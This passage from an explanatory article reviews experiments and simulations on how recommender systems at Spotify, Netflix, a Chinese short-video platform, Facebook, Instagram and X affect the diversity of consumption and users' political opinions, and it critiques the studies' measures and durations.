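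On Spotify, personalised recommendations had the opposite effects. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had not played a podcast on the service before the experiment. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country, while the treatment group saw podcasts chosen by a neural network based on each user's music history.

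Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29%. Among people who played any podcast, it made each person's listening less varied (the entropy of their categories was 11.5% lower) and made listeners less alike (a measure of the differences between them was 6% higher).

Both measures have weaknesses. Someone who plays one podcast with four category tags counts as a more varied listener than someone who plays two different comedy podcasts. The paper's printed formula caps the measure of differences at 0.72 for Spotify's 13 categories, but the reported value for the treatment group is 0.753. The calculation must have used a different version of the formula, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

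Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with the retail experiment to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. A simpler explanation may be that the control groups differed. The retailer's control group saw no panel, while Spotify's saw the same bestseller lists as everyone else of their age group, gender and country. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, a popularity list made randomly paired users more alike than any other recommender did, so replacing such a list with personal recommendations should make people less alike. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because collaborative filtering can make people more alike than they would be without recommendations even if personalisation can make them less alike than a bestseller list would.

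Neither experiment tested the full feedback loop. Spotify based its recommendations on data collected before the test and did not update them. The retailer recalculated its recommendations every three days, but used data from the whole site, where more than three quarters of visitors saw no panel. Its recommender therefore learned mostly from people it had not influenced. If retraining on influenced choices makes people more alike, the effect was probably weaker in this test than it would be on a site that shows recommendations to everyone.

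### A better recommender at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers that ran for 60 days in early 2025. All the authors worked at Netflix. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during the test.

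They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

$$HHI = \sum_j s_j^2$$

where $s_j$ is title $j$'s share of all plays. The index equals the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title, so it is also a measure of how alike viewers are. The improvements lowered it by 1.2% for plays and by 5.7% for recommendations. A chance of 1 in 100 would fall to 0.988 in 100.

Recommendations and plays shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards others in the more popular half of the catalogue. The less popular half gained very little. Users also played 1.2% more distinct titles and watched for 0.37% longer. So viewing became slightly less uniform and each person's range grew slightly, which fits neither the diversity paradox nor the filter bubble.

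Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how much data a recommender needs. When it has too little data on who would enjoy a less popular title, it recommends hits instead. A better algorithm can learn from fewer plays, but titles that hardly anyone has watched still provide too little data. This explanation fits the simulations on Amazon data, in which the recommenders that drew on the fewest items made customers most alike.

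The experiment can't show whether Netflix viewers are more alike than they would be without recommendations, because both groups had a sophisticated recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewers' choices to estimate that replacing the recommender with random suggestions would reduce engagement by 16% and hardly increase the diversity of what people watch. The researchers checked the model with a randomised experiment, but the 16% is still a prediction, because Netflix did not run the random system.

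### A campaign that may have retrained the recommender

A campaign that backfired provides some field evidence of the loop itself. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. It raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until one of the videos had appeared in the user's feed.

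Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

They attribute this to the recommender having underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them such videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign produced new data, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. On Spotify, by contrast, where the experiment's recommendations did not adapt, the effects faded quickly after the test.

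The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the platform did not run a version in which the recommender ignored the new data. Some users may have looked for more videos of a celebrity they had just discovered. The effect is also surprisingly large for a single promotion of a video that generally lasted less than 30 seconds. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a sleep reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the 2.18% increase is an average over the whole treatment group and came entirely from the extra 16% who received a reminder, their use rose by about 13% of the average user's time.

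If the explanation is right, an experiment that stops measuring when an intervention ends can miss much of the intervention's effect. Even then, the loop may not make users more alike, because showing celebrity videos to people who already wanted them may make the feed fit their separate tastes better.

### Political recommendations

Experiments on opinion have produced more null results. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for about three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with posts in reverse chronological order, and another reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, according to the summary in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization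 via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024).

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A balanced algorithm offered two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the previous video and one from the other.

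The slanted algorithm changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. These three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the two statistically significant ones were 0.03 and 0.05. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched increasingly extreme videos. Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found no substantial effect on political attitudes.

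However, the two algorithms led to similar viewing. With the slanted algorithm, someone who chooses at random has a 75% chance of picking a second video on the same side as the first. Because each list depends only on the previous video, the chance falls to 62.5% for the third, 56% for the fourth and 53% for the fifth. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced algorithm, a difference of about half a video over four choices. Among participants with clear views on the issue, the measured difference was 12 percentage points for conservatives and 6 for liberals.

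The first video did affect people with moderate views, by two to three times the smallest algorithmic effect that the experiments could reliably detect. If people choose at random, changing the first video from one side to the other changes the side of one or two of the five videos. If persuasion is proportional to the number of videos, a difference of half a video would have an effect close to the smallest detectable one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one session with slanted recommendations has little effect, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a feed that changes hundreds of videos over a year. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

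Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile content people saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 US users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. A language model identified political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts down the feed, which reduced exposure by 91%. In the other, it added more, which increased exposure by 23%.

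Participants then rated their feelings towards people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these differences with roughly three years of change in American partisan animosity. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. Neither change significantly affected how much people used X, so a platform might be able to reduce hostility without people using it much less.

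This experiment shows that the posts people see can affect how they feel about the other side within a week. It does not show that personalisation drives people's opinions apart, since two groups can come to dislike each other more without changing their positions on taxes or gun control.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

A later experiment on X found effects on users' opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Some had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in both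 directions.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that people who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had little effect on people's views or whom they followed, according to Nature Asia.

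Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. Their chronological feeds therefore still showed posts from accounts the algorithm had helped them find. This resembles the simulations in which a recommender changes the network, so removing it does not restore the earlier situation.

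This finding may help explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram, where many participants had already spent years with an algorithmic feed. But Facebook's algorithm may also have had less political influence than X's. And on X, people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment might be easier to influence than those who had not.

People can all shift in the same direction and stay as far apart as before, so such a shift is different from polarisation. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, though the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, notes that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

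### Short experiments and slow change

A short experiment that finds no effect can't rule out slow change. Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a feed pulls opinions towards 1. With steady drift, each opinion moves 0.05% of the remaining distance to 1 each day. With an anchor, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the feed moves each opinion 0.09% of the remaining distance to 1 each day, but the anchor pulls it back by 1.41% of its distance from 0.5.

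| Time with the feed | Shift with steady drift | Shift with an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Seven weeks | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Three months | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| One year | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| Five years | 0.299 | 0.030 |

A three-month experiment that can reliably detect only shifts of 0.03 or more would probably find no shift in either case, even though people eventually move most of the way to the extreme under steady drift and stop close to where they started with the anchor.

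The null result still limits how fast opinions can drift. If an experiment shows that three months of exposure moves people's opinions by less than 0.03, steady drift must be slower than about 0.07% of the gap per day. Drift just below that rate could still shift opinions by 0.36 over five years.

For the same reason, a simulation of slow drift is not evidence that such drift happens. A modeller can get a large change or almost none over five simulated years, depending on which rule they use. Data from the first three months would barely distinguish the two rules, so the long-run result depends on an assumption that the experiment has not tested.

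Removing an algorithm for a few weeks reveals even less about its past influence. After five years of steady drift, a person's opinion is at 0.80. If the platform then removes the algorithm, the drift stops, but nothing pulls the opinion back. People who keep the algorithm for another seven weeks move only 0.005 further, so the experiment would show almost no difference between the groups, although the algorithm had already moved both by 0.30.

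Researchers could learn more by assigning people to different feeds when they first join a platform and surveying them repeatedly for a year or longer. To study retraining, they would also need to train a separate recommender on each group's choices, because a shared one lets one group's choices influence what the others see. But new users may differ from established ones, and each separate recommender would have less data.

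### Fitting simulations to platform data

Simulations could help to connect results measured over weeks with effects over years if researchers estimated the simulations' rules from data. Most recommender simulations only illustrate a mechanism, but Gausen, Guo and Luk (2024), in *An approach to sociotechnical transparency of social media algorithms using agent-based modelling*, tried to replicate a real platform more closely. They used data from X to calibrate and test a model of how its algorithm weighs different signals when it chooses posts on a topic.

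They argue that such a model can work without the platform's cooperation and lets researchers change one part of the system at a time. But an accurate model may still have the wrong estimated weights, because different rules can produce the same pattern, as filtering and intolerance did in the earlier example of five people with different opinions. Mistaking one for the other could lead to bad advice about whether to change the recommender.

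Researchers also have limited data. Barlacchi and colleagues chose their Amazon and Last.fm data because they knew of no other large public datasets that follow people's actual consumption over time. The Last.fm records date from 2006 to 2008. Researchers can't tell the adoption rate from these records, so the simulations show what would happen at each rate but not which rate is realistic.

To measure adoption, researchers would need to know what the platform showed each person, including the items the person ignored, and where each item appeared on the page. The platform would also have to make some recommendations at random, as in the MovieLens experiment, so that researchers could separate the recommender's influence from its skill at predicting what people would have chosen anyway. To model the loop, they would also need the date of each retraining and the data used for it. To model opinion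 change, they would need repeated surveys of the same people, linked to what those people saw. For simulations with language-model agents, they would need the same kind of evidence about how people respond to posts.

Gausen and colleagues want regulators to press platforms to share datasets that outsiders specify. The sharing would have to protect users' privacy, because a record of everything someone saw and believed could help a predictor manipulate them. With the shared data, researchers could fit a model to one experiment and test it on another. For example, a model fitted to people who switched X's algorithm on should also predict the much smaller effect on those who switched it off.
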